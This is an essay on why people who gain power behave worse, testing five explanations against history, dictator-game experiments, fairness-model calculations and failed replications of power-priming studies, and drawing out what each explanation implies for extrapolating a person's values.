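# How acquiring power changes people's values, and what that means for extrapolating them

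## The question, and five explanations of why the powerful behave badly

Political thinkers have long written about how power affects the people who hold it, and experimental psychologists took up the subject fairly recently. People commonly say that power corrupts, meaning that those who gain control over others come to behave worse than they did before, or worse than they promised. Few writers on the subject doubt that this happens, but they disagree about why. Some think power changes what people care about. Others think people still care about the same things and something else explains their conduct. The disagreement matters for how to choose and restrain leaders, and for value extrapolation, the more theoretical project of working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

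An invented case helps to distinguish the explanations. A reformer runs for president in a country where presidents have long ruled by decree. She promises to give parliament control of the budget, give the courts the right to strike down her orders, and leave after one term. She wins, but three years later she still rules by decree, the courts bill has stalled, and her party is drafting an amendment that would let her run again. Her old supporters want to know why she isn't doing what she promised.

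### Power and values

Power here means the discretion and means to impose one's will on others, in wording that follows Sturm and Antonakis's *Interpersonal Power*, a review of research from psychology and management. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, points out that power has two parts that can vary separately, the options open to a leader and the number of people who depend on the leader's choice. The reformer gained more of both when she became president. She could make speeches and cast one vote in opposition, but now she can appoint, dismiss and decree, and her decisions affect the whole country.

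Many psychologists define power more narrowly, as control over resources that other people value. Sturm and Antonakis object with the example of a promise. If one person has promised to help another and values her word too much to break it, the person she promised has power over her without controlling anything she needs. By that reasoning, the voters had power over the reformer for as long as she cared about keeping her word, and part of the puzzle is how they lost it. The philosopher DesAutels (2016), in *Power, Virtue, and Vice*, distinguishes power over other people from power to get things done. A president too weak to pass the courts bill could not keep her promise either, so having power cannot by itself explain the reformer's failure.

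A person's values are what she cares about for its own sake. Her conduct also depends on her incentives and beliefs, so it can change even when her values don't. A president who cares about sharing power may still cling to it because she expects the army to topple a weak government, or because her aides have told her that parliament is full of thieves. The reformer's conduct has plainly changed, but whether her values have changed is disputed.

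### Five explanations

Perhaps the reformer was like this all along, and people like her win elections more often than others. This explanation is called *selection*. *Power as Active Self* (Guinote and Chen, 2018) reports that people who want to dominate hold more than their share of top positions. It adds that someone with a strong desire for power may deliberately put the group first while she is rising, then turn to her own interests once she reaches the top. The political scientist Brian Klaas writes in *Corruptible* that power "attracts the corruptible". If selection is the full explanation, the reformer made her promise to get elected, and a citizen picked by lot for the presidency would have behaved better.

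In the *release* explanation, power removes restraints and a person acts on wishes she already had, so the reformer's promise may have been sincere. She believed in sharing power and also liked getting her own way. While she depended on colleagues and donors, she kept that liking in check, perhaps without noticing. Guinote and Chen describe power holders as expressing themselves more authentically and with less care for consequences. Robert Caro, the biographer of Robert Moses and Lyndon Johnson, told Smithsonian Magazine that he does not believe power always corrupts, but that "power reveals." Release need not produce bad conduct, since a person may have been suppressing generous wishes. It combines easily with selection, because the people who succeed in politics may have more suppressed wishes to act on.

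In an *incentive effect*, a person's values stay the same, but office brings new rewards and penalties, so she acts differently. This explanation doesn't require her to have had hidden wishes. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) sets out a theory of this kind. A leader who needs broad support to stay in office has to provide things that benefit everyone, such as security and sound economic policy. A leader who depends on a small circle does better by paying off its members. If the reformer finds that a few generals and party bosses can remove her, and that they want contracts and have no interest in courts, she may put off reform each year to stay in office until the next, perhaps because she still wants to carry it out.

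In an *information effect*, power changes what the president is told or notices. Aides bring good news, petitioners flatter, and she comes to believe that the country is content and unready for the courts bill. Her own inattention can also mislead her. Guinote and Chen describe an experiment in which hotel managers spent less time than their subordinates reading about the personal attributes of simulated job candidates. They also report that power holders pay attention to people who are useful to their goals. That complicates the explanation, because what a president fails to notice may depend on what she wants.

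The last possibility is *value change*. The reformer meant her promise and no longer does, because she has come to care about ruling for its own sake or has stopped caring about the people she rules. Bendahan and colleagues observe that corruption ordinarily means individual moral deterioration leading to abuse of power, so anyone who says "power corrupts" has partly assumed this explanation.

In their pure forms, the explanations make different predictions about what happens when the reformer loses office, and about what would have happened if she had governed under strict checks from her first day.

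| Explanation | If she loses office | If she takes office under strict checks |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | She goes on seeking command, inside her party or through a comeback | She stays within the limits and works to loosen them |
| Release | The old restraints return and her conduct improves; the wish remains | The wish stays hidden, or shows only where nobody can stop her |
| Incentive effect | Her conduct changes as soon as the rewards do; she may campaign for shared power again and mean it | She shares power, because her survival depends on it |
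| Information effect | She learns what her aides kept from her and changes course after a delay, with some surprise | A free press and hostile questions correct her; a bare veto blocks her acts and leaves her mistaken |
| Value change | She goes on wanting to rule, at least for a time | She behaves well while her values may drift; if the checks later fall away, she acts worse than she would have on her first day |

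### Why her conduct seldom settles the matter

Many of the entries in the right-hand column would look the same to an outside observer. Under strict checks the reformer mostly behaves, whatever is going on inside her. Loss of office seems a more promising test, but it can miss some changes in values. If she cares about ruling only while she rules, her values will revert when she leaves, and she will look like someone who merely responded to incentives. Strict checks also reduce a president's power as well as restraining her, because power consists partly of options. If power alters values, hers will therefore change less.

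The rule of Leopold II comes close to the ideal test. He was King of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, and he also personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium, as Bueno de Mesquita recounts, he backed a large public works programme in 1886 and an 1889 law that barred children under twelve from working. In the Congo during the same years, his agents used forced labour to meet rubber quotas, cut off hands and killed people on a vast scale. Ten million people may have died. Because Leopold ruled both places at once, neither selection nor a change in him over time can explain the contrast. Bueno de Mesquita attributes it to incentives, since Leopold needed broad support in Belgium but only hired gunmen in the Congo.

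One objection is that Leopold may have cared about Belgians but not about Congolese. Bueno de Mesquita answers that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, later plundered the same country in much the same way. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for Leopold. Distance may also have played some part, since Leopold never went to the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the murderous Leopold was the real one, because only in the Congo was he free to choose. This adds a release explanation to the incentive one, and it is open to doubt because a ruler without checks also faces incentives, in this case an enormous fortune in rubber. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that leaders who need broad support must act as if they were civic-minded, and that it is hard to tell whether they are.

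Powerful people's conduct can also look worse than before even if they haven't changed. Leading Blog's *Corruptible* (2022), a summary of Klaas's book, lists four reasons. Leaders face choices where every option is bad. They get better with practice at wrongs they always meant to commit. They have more opportunities to do harm, and to more people. And the public watches them more closely. The third reason follows from the definition of power, because the same wish does more damage in someone with more options and more dependants.

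*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a general result behind these difficulties. It models a person as a reward function *R*, which records how much she values each act in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer wants to recover *R* but sees only her policy *π* = *p*(*R*), the complete list of what she does in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can produce *π* whatever the values are, so observed behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values.

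Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem either. Any sensible pair (*p*, *R*) has a counterpart (−*p*, −*R*), in which the values are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the description is hardly longer. In the reformer's case, one account is that she wants to keep power and pursues it competently, and the other is that she wants to share power and gets everything backwards. People reject the second account because they already assume a good deal about how human beings plan, not because her conduct refutes it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method for inferring values must build in such assumptions.

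Research on power is still possible despite the theorem, since people share many such assumptions and some are safe. But it needs evidence from beyond a leader's record in office. Bendahan and colleagues assign power in the laboratory, which removes selection because the participants did not seek the position. Comparing people before and after they gain office helps in a different way, as do private papers, which entered the discussion through a famous quarrel between two Victorian historians.

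### Lord Acton's letter

Lord Acton wrote "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in a private letter about how to write history. Acton, a Catholic and a liberal, had reviewed two volumes of a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who edited the *English Historical Review*. He sent Creighton the review for the journal, and in his covering letter called it "the work of an enemy" (extracts in *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*). Creighton printed the review but objected in private (First Things, *Power and corruption*). Acton's letter about power was his reply, sent from Cannes on April 5, 1887.

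The full exchange, in Acton and Creighton's *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, is more about blame than psychology. Creighton had written that later generations should be slow to condemn people in authority. Acton refused to presume that popes and kings did no wrong. He thought any presumption should be against those who held power, and should be stronger the more power they had, because the law had seldom held them to account and historians had to make up for it. He argued that anyone who would hang an obscure man like Ravaillac, the assassin of Henry IV of France, should also hang Elizabeth I, if it was true that she asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart.

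So Acton's famous sentence supports a rule about the burden of proof, and he doesn't explain how power corrupts. He adds that great men are almost always bad, even when they have influence but no authority, and that authority makes them worse. Selection explains the first claim at least as well as corruption does. Creighton says more about causes in his reply of April 9. He calls the popes men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and hampered by having to act for an institution, and he remarks that "what they did was not always what they tried to do". Temptation suggests release, the demands of the institution suggest incentives, and bad information could explain some of the gap between what the popes tried to do and what they did.

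The historian Herbert Butterfield later objected that Acton's thesis might excuse a historical figure as readily as condemn one (the passage is reproduced by the online library Eliohs). If the papacy would have corrupted anybody, the individual pope is partly its victim. How much this excuses him depends on why the powerful behave badly, and it doesn't excuse a man who sought the office in order to do what he did in it. Where motives were uncertain, Acton advised historians to work from private correspondence. In the rules for historians that accompany his letter, he wrote that "Character is tested by true sentiments more than by conduct". The reformer's diary would therefore be better evidence of her motives than her decrees, though she may deceive herself in it.

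### What value extrapolation has to assume

Value extrapolation starts from the difference between what a person asks for and what she wants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not help him, since he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to harder questions by asking what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the improvements more plainly as more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. Yudkowsky proposed the method as a goal for a very advanced AI, but philosophers have long used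 a similar device, the fully informed advisor, to define what is good for a person.

Suppose someone extrapolates the reformer's values. Under an information effect, she is like Fred, because she has false beliefs about her country and the method is meant to correct false beliefs. Under an incentive effect, she has the same values in and out of office, and the extrapolation only has to set aside the pressures of the job. Under selection or release, her values included a wish to dominate from the start, which makes the task less pleasant, but there is still only one set of values to extrapolate. Yudkowsky also has an answer for wishes like this. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes to become someone who hates nobody, the extrapolation should follow the person Fred wishes to be. The reformer, however, may have no wish to lose her love of command.

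Value change is harder to accommodate because there are now two sets of values from which the method could start. Yudkowsky remarks in passing that most successful revolutions go on to fail at "being nice", but he does not say whether the revolutionaries' values changed. If the reformer's values changed in office, the candidate would be appalled by the president she became, and the president may regard her earlier self as naive. More information might not make the two agree, because the candidate could learn exactly what she would come to want in office, and why, and still not want it.

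## What people do when given real power over others' money

In two experiments published in 2015, Bendahan and colleagues assigned power at random, which rules out selection, though they gave people only small amounts of it. Both experiments used the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide money with others. The researchers preferred it to power primes, tasks such as recalling a time in charge, because they wanted leaders to hold real power over real money when they decided.

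### One decision, with more power or less

For Study 1, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly chose 162 of them to be leaders. The rest were followers, who sat in the same room as the leaders, but no leader knew which followers were hers. Each leader had one or three followers and three or four ways to divide the money. Leaders saw only their own version of the game and made a single decision. The table gives the payoffs in points, with 100 points worth $5.60.

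| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (four-option games only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The instruction sheet labelled one option the default and numbered the others, without describing any as good or bad. The two antisocial options paid the leader more than the default but left the group as a whole with less, because the followers lost a total of 6 points for every 5 the leader gained, whether there were one or three followers. Bendahan and colleagues counted either choice as corrupt. The antisocial option paid the leader an extra $2.80, and the very antisocial option an extra $8.40.

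Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of making an antisocial choice, according to a statistical model of the decisions. The chance was 59% for leaders who had a fourth option, 61% for those who had three followers, and 78% for those who had both. Differences in what leaders knew are unlikely to explain these results, since every leader had the consequences for each follower in writing.

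Even the leaders with the least power controlled nearly everything their follower would earn, so the experiment compares leaders who had some power with leaders who had somewhat more. Bendahan and colleagues described similar games to 90 other students, who rated the leader's power on a seven-point scale. The average rating rose from 4.7 for the weakest position to 5.8 for the strongest. That difference is modest compared with the doubling of antisocial choices, which is one reason to look closely at the payoffs as well as the leaders.

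### Leaders who had said what was right

Study 2 made it possible to compare what leaders did with what they had said a leader should do. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked participants which option a responsible leader should choose, and then announced the results. About 81% named the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial option.

The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All started with one follower and three options, and 96 kept that setup throughout. The other 72, picked at random, gained two more followers at the start of Stage 2 and the very antisocial option at the start of Stage 3. The stakes were higher than in Study 1, and leaders earned $59 on average.

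Most leaders had not named the antisocial option as the responsible one. Among those leaders, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never made an antisocial choice in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Gaining power made a large difference, but 53% of the leaders whose power didn't change also broke the standard they had endorsed. Naming the responsible choice had cost them nothing, and much of the gap between what leaders endorsed and what they did appeared as soon as they had money at stake.

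Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing antisocially in all five rounds of a stage rose from .20 to .25 when they got more followers, and then to .39 when they got the extra option. The first increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06), while the second was clear. Among leaders whose power stayed the same, the chance remained close to .14, so being in charge for longer did not by itself make people worse. But the extra option always came after the extra followers, so its effect can't be separated from that of having held greater power for a while.

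Bendahan and colleagues had also given the participants a personality questionnaire seven weeks earlier. Those who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but gaining power increased their antisocial choices about as much as anyone else's. Other personality traits, which a separate literature covers, may matter more. The researchers conclude that even honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives" after a taste of power. The choices alone don't support a conclusion that strong, because the researchers polled participants on their views only before the game. A leader who took the money may still have thought that a responsible leader would leave it.

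### The testosterone result

Testosterone seemed to matter more than honesty. Bendahan and colleagues measured it from saliva three weeks before the game and found that gaining power increased antisocial choices among leaders with low testosterone, but more than twice as much among those with high testosterone.

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, report something similar. They told some participants that they would be the boss of a group task and divide the group's earnings, and told others that everyone would have equal control. Bosses were more willing than participants with equal control to agree, for example, that there is nothing wrong with occasionally taking credit for a subordinate's idea, but only among people with high testosterone. The group task never took place, so nobody had the chance to misuse anything,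 and the evidence that testosterone made a difference was modest (p = .039). The two teams also defined high testosterone differently. Mead and colleagues compared men only with men and women only with women, which Bendahan and colleagues advise against because it treats a woman with high testosterone for a woman as equivalent to a man with high testosterone for a man.

Larger studies make testosterone look less important. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 1,000 men either testosterone gel or a placebo and had them play several games, including a dictator game in which they could give away up to $10. The men who took testosterone gave about four cents less on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their natural testosterone levels, measured before the dose, didn't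 predict their giving either. Massaccesi and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, measured testosterone in the hair of about a thousand young adults and found no relation to how much they shared in a dictator game.

Neither study gave some people more power than others, so they don't directly test whether testosterone strengthens the effect of power. One also included only men and tested a single dose. But the person who divides the money in a dictator game fully controls it, so if testosterone made people with control greedier, studies of this size should have found some sign of it. The original finding is based on 168 leaders, and it would be unwise to use it to screen candidates for office.

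### A formula for the cost of breaking a norm

Bendahan and colleagues explain their main result with a formula for how satisfied a leader is with a decision. Writing *c* for the psychological cost of breaking a norm, it is

*U*(*x*) = *L* + *l*·*x* − *c*(*p*) · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *x* is how much the leader takes. She starts with *L* and gains *l* for each unit she takes. The norm *n* is the most that other people would accept as justified. She feels no discomfort up to *n*, but each unit beyond it causes her discomfort of *c*(*p*), where *p* is her power.

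A leader always takes at least as much as the norm allows, since this causes her no discomfort. She takes more only if *l*, her gain from each unit, is larger than *c*(*p*), her discomfort at taking each unit beyond the norm when her power is *p*. In this account, power corrupts because *c* falls as *p* rises. Suppose each unit earns her 5 points and each unit beyond the norm causes discomfort equivalent to losing 6 points. She will stop at the norm. If power reduces the discomfort to 4, she comes out a point ahead on every further unit and takes as many as she can.

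Bendahan and colleagues assume that *c* falls, based on earlier experiments in which powerful people took less notice of others and of social norms. They didn't measure *c* in their own leaders. A fall in *c* would also fit several of the five explanations. If a leader respects norms for their own sake and power makes her respect them less, her values have changed. If she has always wanted the money and power only reduces her worry about disapproval, that is release. If she stops noticing what others expect, her values may not have changed.

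The formula makes a fall in *c* necessary because it applies a separate penalty to every unit beyond the norm. If the penalty outweighs the gain from one unit, it also does so for each later unit, so only a change in *c* can tempt the leader, not a bigger prize further beyond the norm. Other assumptions about how people weigh fairness and norms give a different answer.

### Whether fixed values could produce the same choices

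Suppose instead that a leader cares about her own payoff and dislikes being ahead of her followers, and that gaining power leaves both of these as they were. Bendahan and colleagues don't work through this possibility, but their payoffs are enough to do so. The leader's satisfaction can be written as

*U* = own payoff − *β* × (average lead over followers)

where *β* measures how much she dislikes being ahead. A leader with *β* = 0 is purely selfish, and Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from a review of the evidence that such people are a minority. The formula is a simplified version of a widely used model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from that model and put the average *β* at 0.33.

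Take a leader with one follower and three options. The prosocial option gives both of them 210, so she has no lead and her satisfaction is 210. The antisocial option gives her 270 and her follower 130. Her lead is 140, and her satisfaction is 270 − 140*β*. This is more than 210 when *β* is below 60/140, or about 0.43. (The default is never the best choice near this point.)

With three followers, the antisocial option still gives the leader 270 but leaves each follower with 170. Her average lead is only 100, so her satisfaction is 270 − 100*β*, and the antisocial option is now best for any leader whose *β* is below 0.60. With one follower, a leader with *β* = 0.5 would score the antisocial option at 200 and choose the prosocial option, which she scores at 210. With three followers, she would score the antisocial option at 220 and choose it. She cares about fairness as much as before, but she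 acts worse because the same gain now puts her less far ahead of each person she takes it from.

This is possible because, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge, when a leader makes an antisocial gain of 50 points, a single follower loses 60 but three followers lose only 20 each. They defend the design by arguing that officials who raid public funds also take very little from each taxpayer. Keeping each follower's loss at 60 would have required raising the leader's gain, so leaders with more followers would also have stood to gain more money.

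However, dislike of being ahead can't explain the effect of the fourth option. With one follower, the very antisocial option gives the leader 370 and a lead of 360. A leader should prefer it to the prosocial option when *β* is below 160/360, or 0.44, which is hardly different from 0.43. Yet the rate of antisocial choices in Study 1 rose from .39 to .59 with the fourth option.

A second fixed value can account for that increase. Suppose that leaders also dislike choosing any antisocial option, and that doing so feels as bad as losing 20 points, however much they take. With three options, a leader can earn 50 points more than the default by choosing antisocially. With four, she can earn 150 more, and the discomfort is the same. A leader with one follower and *β* = 0.3 would choose the default if she had three options and the very antisocial option if she had four.

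| Followers and options | Rate of antisocial choices in Study 1 | Antisocial if *β* is below (fairness only) | Antisocial if *β* is below (with a flat cost of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | .39 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 1 follower, 4 options | .59 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 3 followers, 3 options | .61 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 followers, 4 options | .78 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The last column matches the observed pattern, including the near tie in the middle. It would require 39% of leaders to have a *β* below 0.27, about 60% to have one below 0.4, and 78% to have one below 0.58, which is plausible if the average is around 0.33. But the match is weak evidence that leaders think this way, because the figure of 20 points was chosen to fit and nobody measured *β* in these students. The discomfort can't be equivalent to a fixed sum of money either, unless it wears off after the first time. Twenty points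 were worth $1.12 in Study 1, but $1.12 was worth 56 points in Study 2, more than the antisocial option earned over the default. No leader who disliked being ahead should then have chosen that option in Study 2, but many leaders did. The calculation shows only that the Study 1 results can be explained without a change in anyone's values.

It also depends on leaders thinking about their average lead rather than adding up everyone's losses. A leader who valued each of a follower's points at 0.6 of her own would choose the antisocial option with one follower but the prosocial option with three, because it would then benefit three people. If most leaders added up losses this way, having more followers should have made leaders in Study 1 behave better.

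There is some evidence that many people don't consider how many others their choices affect. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016) describes games in which one person chose how much of a good to provide to herself or to a poorer participant, at a cost to each of 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 others. People provided less when four others had to pay than when one did, but beyond four the number made no difference on average. In one game with 32 payers, the average choice produced benefits worth 11.2 and costs worth 179.2. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that around 65% of people take others' welfare into account but ignore, in at least some situations, how many others there are. Their participants did respond to the difference between one payer and four, though, and Study 1 compared one follower with three. Averaging therefore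 probably describes many of the leaders in Study 1 fairly well, but some of them poorly.

If it is right, part of what looks like corruption in Study 1 is an incentive effect. People who ignore numbers will behave worse as they gain subjects, because each subject's share of the damage gets smaller. Extrapolating a leader's values would give the same *β* whether we started from her with one follower or with three. We would still have to decide whether her indifference to numbers is one of her values or a mistake she would correct on reflection.

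Bendahan and colleagues suggest an experiment that would better distinguish between the accounts. A leader would keep the same follower, and the same options for dividing money between them, while she gained other followers and other options elsewhere. If her values were fixed and she judged that division by itself, she would go on treating her first follower as before, so treating him worse would probably mean that something about her had changed.

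### A second laboratory

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the design of Study 1 at another European university, with the same payoffs in euros, and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. They added a test of moral reasoning, which the leaders took after learning how many followers and options they had and before dividing the money.

The test was a short form of the Defining Issues Test, which draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. He held that people reason first about rewards and punishments for themselves, later about approval and social rules, and in some cases about justice and the general good. The test presents three dilemmas. One is whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and another is whether to hire a member of a minority in a town prejudiced against minorities.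 Participants rate twelve considerations for each dilemma and rank the four most important. The score is the percentage of weight they give to principled considerations.

Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower on reasoning than leaders with one. The average score was 39, and the gap was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The number of options made no clear difference to the scores.

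The choices showed the reverse pattern. Of the leaders with three options, 25% made an antisocial choice, compared with 51% of those with four. In their own analysis, Giurge and colleagues found that the extra option raised self-interest by 0.61 on a four-point scale, but only leaders with four options could reach the top of that scale, so the percentages are easier to interpret. The number of followers had no detectable effect on choices. Of the leaders with one follower, 39% made an antisocial choice, compared with 36% of those with three.

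So the effect of options appears in both laboratories, while the effect of followers on conduct appears in only one, with a weak result in Study 2. But the effect of options was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 leaders who had been left out because their sessions were too small to keep them properly anonymous. The researchers suggest that people may restrain themselves when they can work out who their followers are.

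Bendahan and colleagues' formula predicts that leaders with more followers will find norms easier to break, and the fixed-fairness calculation predicts the same for a different reason. The missing effect of followers is a problem for both. A higher flat cost of breaking the norm would help explain it. At 40 points, the cut-offs for *β* with three options are 0.09 for one follower and 0.14 for three, so adding followers should lead hardly any more leaders to break the norm. With four options, the cut-offs are 0.33 and 0.50, so some effect should remain. Giurge and colleagues found none, but they had only 43 and 30 leaders in those two groups, too few to rule it out.

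The lower reasoning scores are harder to explain by the payoffs, because a doctor's duty to a dying patient has nothing to do with how many followers a student has. This finding is the closest these experiments come to showing a change in what people care about, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much. The leaders with three followers tended to be in larger sessions, which may have affected them in some other way. They also took the test knowing that they would soon have to choose between their own earnings and other people's, so some may already have been looking for reasons to choose their own.

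Giurge and colleagues also asked whether power changes conduct by changing moral reasoning. Their evidence for this is weak, as they largely accept. Having more followers affected leaders' reasoning but not their choices, while having more options affected their choices but not their reasoning, so reasoning can explain little of power's effect on choices. A model in which power affected choices only through reasoning fit the data poorly. They then used the random assignment of power to estimate the effect of reasoning on choices and found none, although this method had little chance of detecting one. They did find a link using another model, which they specified after seeing the earlier results. In that model, which assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both reasoning and choice, the indirect effect of having more followers was 0.07 on the four-point scale. The link was no longer significant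 when they controlled for the leaders' age, gender, education and work.

### Business students with a few minutes of power

The leaders in all three experiments were students, mostly about 21 years old and mostly in business schools. They played for sums from a few dollars to about a hundred. Their followers were anonymous and could not complain, resign or vote them out. The leaders faced no risk of punishment. Bendahan and colleagues recommend adding that risk to future games because most real leaders consider whether they will get caught. Real leaders also know some of the people they harm, and often have to explain themselves to them.

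The short duration may matter most for the question of values. Study 1 took about fifteen minutes, including the instructions. If ruling gradually makes people care about ruling, or care less about others, an experiment this short would not detect it. When people behave worse within minutes of getting power in a random draw, it looks more like a response to the new situation than a change of character.

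None of these experiments took power away after granting it, so they can't show whether leaders would have gone back to their original choices. Study 2 could have tested this with a fourth stage in which leaders lost their extra followers and the very antisocial option.

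## Studies that make people feel powerful, and which of them replicate

Most psychologists who study power in the laboratory use power primes rather than giving participants control over other people's money. Primes are quick and inexpensive to run, and they supplied much of the evidence behind the popular claim that science has shown power corrupts. Many of the results have since been hard to replicate.

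### A theory about rewards and restraint

Much of this work tested approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. Powerful people can get what they want more easily than others, and fewer people can stop them. According to the theory, this activates the mental system for pursuing rewards, so they feel better, notice opportunities, act sooner and pay less attention to social rules. People without power depend on others, so they watch for threats and hold themselves back. Keltner and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people with power ate more of a limited supply of cookies and were more likely to chew with their mouths open and get crumbs on the table.

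This is mainly a release explanation. Presumably everyone wanted a cookie, and the powerful felt freer to take one. But *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) leaves open whether power increases people's desires or only their attention to the desires they already have. Its experiments don't separate the two, and an increase in desire would be closer to value change.

Galinsky and his co-authors also introduced the recall task. Some participants write about "a particular incident in which you had power over another individual", describing what happened and how they felt. Others write about a time when someone had power over them, and a control group may write about the previous day. The researchers wanted to avoid a problem with assigning roles. Someone assigned to be a manager may act decisively because she thinks managers should, or because she has more on her mind.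 Khademi, Schmid Mast and Zehnder (2021) call the recall task probably the most widely used way of priming power.

### Three well-known findings

*From Power to Action* contains three experiments. In the first, the researchers told 32 students and university staff that one person in each group would manage the others in building a Lego model and would divide a $15 bonus. Before building, everyone played a hand of simulated blackjack, holding 16 against a dealer's 10. Taking another card improves the odds, though most professional players don't take one in that position. Twelve of the 13 managers took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates.

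In the second, students who had done the recall task sat in front of a fan that blew in their faces, without knowing whether they were allowed to touch it. Of the 26 who had recalled having power, 18 moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 14 of the 33 who had recalled lacking it. Both results were only just statistically significant. The first experiment would have missed the threshold if one fewer manager had taken a card, and the second if one fewer student in the power group had touched the fan.

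The third experiment is the most relevant to corruption. Some of the 155 business students could take up to ten points per round from a shared pool that would disappear if the group took too much. Others could give up to ten of their own points to a pool that needed contributions. Students who had recalled having power took more and gave more, and the researchers concluded that power leads to action whether the action is good or bad. Taken separately, though, only the difference in giving was statistically significant. The power group gave 5.4 points a round, compared with 4.1 in the control group. It took 7.2 points, compared with 6.7, a difference that could easily be chance.

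In 2006 Galinsky, Magee and two colleagues reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. In their best-known experiment, people who had recalled having power were more likely to draw a capital E on their own foreheads so that it looked backwards to an onlooker. In another, 42 students imagined that a colleague had a bad meal at a restaurant and then emailed the friend who had recommended it, calling the place "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend couldn't. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm. The difference between the groups was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. If it were real, it would help explain how an information effect arises.

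In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) tested whether power widens the gap between the standards people set and what they do. In the first of five experiments, 61 Dutch students did the recall task. Half then judged whether it is acceptable to overstate travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in a private cubicle for lottery tickets and reported for themselves how many they had won. Students who had recalled having power were harsher in the group that judged expenses (*p* = .08) and claimed more tickets in the group that rolled dice (*p* = .04).

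In the next three experiments, 172 students judged either other people or themselves for speeding when late, leaving income off a tax return, or keeping an abandoned bicycle. Students who felt powerful judged others more strictly than the powerless students did, and themselves more leniently. In the fifth experiment, with 105 students, only those who recalled power they felt entitled to showed this double standard. Those who recalled power they hadn't deserved judged themselves more harshly than they judged others.

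Only the dice task measured conduct. Each student also judged either herself or other people, but not both, so the experiments compare groups and can't show that any individual was a hypocrite. If the finding is right, power leaves people's moral rules in place or makes them stricter, but leads people to exempt themselves. Someone might give up that exemption after careful thought, in which case extrapolating her values would remove it.

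### The Stapel inquiry

Diederik Stapel, second author on the hypocrisy paper, lost his post at Tilburg University in 2011 after colleagues discovered that he had invented data. Committees in Tilburg, Groningen and Amsterdam then examined all 137 of his publications. They found fraud in 55 papers and serious evidence of fraud in another 10, according to Levelt (2013), who chaired the Tilburg committee. *Levelt* (2012), an article in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers, dates the earliest confirmed case to 2004. It adds that the committees harshly criticised the research culture in which nobody had noticed the fraud.

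*Power Increases Hypocrisy* does not appear to be one of the fraudulent papers. The journal has not retracted it, and Lammers and Galinsky still cited it as evidence in 2017. But honest data can also mislead, especially when samples are small, and across the five experiments Lammers and colleagues had only about 14 students for each combination of conditions they compared.

### What larger samples found

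The largest test of a power prime was part of *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which repeated ten psychological findings at 20 North American universities and in an online sample. One of the ten was the sarcastic email study, and the team consulted the original researchers about the procedure. Among 2,969 participants, the difference between people who recalled having power and people who recalled lacking it was *d* = 0.03, compared with *d* = 0.77 in the original study. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.10, so any effect on this task is probably tiny. The effect was no larger among people who wrote longer essays about power.

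The letter-on-the-forehead experiment has replicated little better. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the experiment in person and ran versions of it online with American and British participants. Only the online American results were in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. Its confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.33, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

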